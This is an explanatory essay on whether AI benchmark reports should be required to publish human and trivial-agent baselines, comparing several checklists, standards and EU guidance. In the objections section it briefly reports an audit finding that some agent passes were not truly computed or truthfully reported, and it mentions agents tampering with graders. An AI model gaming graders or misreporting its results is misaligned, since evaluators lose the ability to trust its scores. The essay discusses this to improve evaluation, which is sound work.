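Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is advice for people who build or use agent benchmarks. Two of its 13 items on reporting concern baselines. The first is to report results for a non-AI baseline, such as human experts, and the second is to report results for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues based the first on good practice in existing benchmarks and the second on problems with τ-bench.

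*STREAM* is a voluntary standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. Version 1 covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a higher standard for full credit. A developer that uses a human baseline should report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- their results, with the statistical uncertainty and any differences between their test and the model's
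- how much time they had, what resources they could use and, for full credit, how the developer motivated them

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative, and should provide another way to interpret the score. For example, a panel of experts could agree on which scores would be worrying, or a model that isn't among the most capable could be compared with a stronger one. The model report itself has to include all of this, so human scores in a benchmark's original paper don't count.

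The 28 criteria do not include reporting a trivial agent's score. Developers are supposed to describe the answer format, and readers can often use that description to work out what guessing would score, but not what a less obvious shortcut would score.

*STREAM* refers developers to a checklist for running human comparisons, which Wei and colleagues published with their review of 115 human baselines. It cites their work when it recommends calculating in advance how many participants a study needs, reporting uncertainty for people as well as models, and disclosing when people took a shortened test.

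Government guidance is less specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide, which still seems to be a draft, is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), cites the January version and builds on it.

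The NAAIMES guide says evaluators should consider human or AI baselines, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. When evaluators want to compare AI with other ways of doing a task, it recommends a validated, statistically robust baseline, so that readers can tell whether a score of 10 percent is strong or poor. An evaluator can follow this advice and still omit a baseline without giving a reason.

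The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to use baselines. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show this another way.

According to the NAAIMES guide, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the evaluators meant to test rather than a flaw in the set-up. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. A trivial agent's score could be evidence of internal validity, although the requirement does not specify a particular baseline. The Code also calls for companies to describe how scores compare with human baselines, where applicable, in their reports to the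 EU's AI Office.

| Document | Legal status | Comparison it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' checklist | Advice | A non-AI baseline and a trivial agent |
| *STREAM* | Voluntary standard | A human baseline, or a reason for its absence and another comparison |
| Wei and colleagues' checklist | Advice | None required, but sets out how to do a human baseline well |
| NAAIMES guide | Advice from government bodies | "Consider" a human or AI baseline |
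| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but supports compliance with binding law | A human baseline where applicable |

Only Zhu and colleagues, in their checklist, explicitly recommend a trivial agent, the baseline that takes the least effort to run. Ren and colleagues likewise recommend, rather than require, publishing each safety benchmark's correlation with general capability.

### Arguments for a requirement

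The simplest argument for requiring baselines is their low cost, which holds for trivial agents and usually for plain prompts, but not for human baselines. In *STREAM*'s invented example of a good human baseline, 15 experts work up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. The biology trial with an internet-only control group cost $1.9 million. Low cost is therefore a good reason to require a floor for every automated test, but not a human trial for every model.

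Another advantage of a baseline is that outsiders can check it when the benchmark is public. Anyone can rerun the trivial agent, which is how Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scores 38 percent on τ-bench's airline tasks. Outsiders can't do this with a private test. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, for instance, included results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but no example question.

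*STREAM* offers a partial solution for private tests. A developer may leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The same body could also run a trivial agent on the private test. Publishing the agent's score would reveal almost nothing about the questions.

The most important benefit of requiring baselines would be finding broken tests before people rely on them. Yao and colleagues published τ-bench in 2024, and the do-nothing result appeared the following year. If they had needed to report a trivial agent's score, they would probably have noticed the problem in time to change the tasks or the grader. CogArena changed its scoring after running a random agent.

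A second baseline can expose a problem that the first one misses. On BIRD, the do-nothing agent's score did not reveal the errors in the answer key, but Zhu and colleagues' example report also includes a human expert's score, 92.96 percent. In a checked sample, 11.65 percent of the reference queries were wrong. If correct answers always failed when the reference query was wrong, an expert who made no mistakes would score only about 88 percent. Perhaps some wrong queries happen to return the right data, the expert's score came from different questions, or the expert made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers. Evaluators would have to find out why the score is so high before treating it as the human level.

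Requiring a baseline would expose only the faults that the chosen baseline happens to trigger, which is a reason to choose baselines carefully and run more than one. Even an incomplete check, though, can catch a fault as large as the one in τ-bench.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that readers might see a low baseline score and assume that the test is sound. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) show how many other things can be wrong with a passing score. They audited five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. For each pass, they checked whether the benchmark's grader gave the same result when rerun, whether the agent had really computed its answer, whether it had reported the outcome truthfully, and whether five repeated runs gave similar scores.

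Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42 percent of 180 passes did. The standard is strict and rejects a pass if, for example, the researchers couldn't rerun the grader offline, so some rejected passes may reflect real successes. But readers could not have used a trivial agent's score, however low, to tell which passes to trust.

These results are a reason to require more than a baseline, but not to drop it, since a score without a baseline can also give false assurance. Evaluators can reduce the risk by stating which explanation the baseline rules out. For example, readers are less likely to misread "An agent that does nothing scores 4 percent" if evaluators add that the benchmark's makers haven't checked whether an agent can tamper with the grader.

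Critics may also fear that developers will treat a baseline requirement as a formality. Zhu and colleagues' checklist gives one point for each item, and τ-bench met 6 of the 13 items on reporting. Publishing the do-nothing agent's result would have raised this score to 7, so someone who looked only at the total would have thought better of the benchmark, even though the result shows that its airline scores are hard to interpret.

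Readers would still have benefited, because they could have seen that GPT-4o did worse on the airline tasks than an agent that does nothing. Requiring developers to publish the baseline therefore has some value even if they have no interest in it, provided that readers look at the baseline result and not at a compliance score.

*STREAM* uses concrete questions to try to prevent superficial compliance. For example, they cover the experience of the people who wrote the test questions, not just how the developer made the test. Applying *STREAM* still takes judgement. In most cases, two of the researchers who assessed the three model reports worked independently and then met with the third researcher to settle their differences, a few of which they had to resolve by majority vote. *STREAM* covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly flawed evaluation.

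A developer could satisfy a requirement to report a baseline by choosing whichever one favours its model. One remedy is for the makers of a benchmark to publish a standard set of baselines that everyone who reports a score must include. The makers also have an interest in choosing low-scoring baselines, because a high-scoring one makes their test look bad, but they choose before they know which future models the comparison will favour. On a public benchmark, outsiders can also add a stronger baseline, as Kapoor and colleagues did for HumanEval.

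If a requirement forced evaluators to publish their tasks, the tasks could end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. The effect on comparisons depends on the baseline. A do-nothing agent can't learn from published tasks, so its score stays the same while the models' scores rise. A plain prompt uses a language model that may have seen the tasks, so its score may rise along with the elaborate agent's. Companion tasks are the most vulnerable, because if the easy task enters the training data and the hard one doesn't, evaluators will predict too high a score on the hard one.

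Evaluators can meet a baseline requirement by publishing the baseline's code and score while keeping the test questions private. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example question gives readers useful information while preserving many of the benefits of a private test.

Some risks may have no simple baseline. Before July 2026, few people would have known what baseline to use for the behaviour of 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Evaluators who had to report one might have used a single agent working alone, and its good behaviour would have been misleading. This is a strong objection to requiring a number in every case, but a weaker one to a rule that lets evaluators explain why they have no suitable comparison, since readers would learn from the explanation that nobody yet knows how to interpret the result.

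### Universal, "report or explain" and voluntary rules

Letting developers decide which baselines to report avoids meaningless numbers, but developers are more likely to publish the comparisons that suit them. Suppose that running baselines for 100 evaluations would produce 80 harmless results and 20 embarrassing ones. If developers publish half of the harmless results and a tenth of the embarrassing ones, readers see 42 baselines, of which two (5 percent) are embarrassing. Of the 58 evaluations without a published baseline, 18 (31 percent) would have embarrassing results. Readers who judged all 100 evaluations by the published baselines would be far too optimistic, because the overall share is 20 percent.

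When reporting baselines is voluntary, a missing baseline should therefore make readers somewhat more suspicious, but not very suspicious, because in this example most developers who published no baseline had nothing to hide.

No single baseline is informative for every evaluation, although a universal rule would remove this selection. An agent that does nothing gets 0 percent on BIRD and a perfect score on a test that counts harmful tool calls, and neither result is very informative about the test. In a study of how much a model helps people, the useful comparison is with people who don't have the model. Official guidance also seems to be moving away from uniform tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which sets out a method for organisations to build evaluations for their own purposes.

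The intermediate option is to "report or explain why not". *STREAM* already does this for human baselines, and usefully requires a developer that gives no human scores to provide another comparison as well as an explanation. For full credit, the explanation needs supporting details, such as a cost estimate if the developer says a human baseline would be too expensive.

How well this kind of rule works depends on which excuses it accepts. *STREAM* accepts that human scores may be uninformative if models already score far above experts. As models improve, this excuse will apply to more tests, and the developers of the strongest models will be able to use it most often. They would then rely on the alternative comparison, which may be just another model. *STREAM* warns that comparing models only with one another can hide how capable they have become. If each of five successive models scores 4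 points higher than the one before, every report can truthfully describe a small increase, even though scores have risen 20 points in total.

A developer in this position could still compare people who have the model with people who don't. That comparison stays informative even when the model far outscores experts, because it measures what the model adds to what people can do on their own. It is also the most expensive comparison, so a rule would have to let developers run it occasionally instead of for every release.

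A mix of rules is probably best. For automatically graded tests, there is a good case for requiring every report to include results for at least one trivial agent, chosen by the benchmark's makers before release. Running one costs almost nothing, and an uninformative result does little harm. For simple methods, companion tasks and human comparisons, a "report or explain" rule fits better because their cost and usefulness vary so much. An outside body would need the power to reject poor explanations, since developers could otherwise reuse the same sentence in every report.

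The EU Code asks for human baselines "where applicable", which lets a company decide that none applies. With a small change, the Code could become a "report or explain" rule, under which a company that omits a human baseline would be asked to give its reason and provide another comparison.
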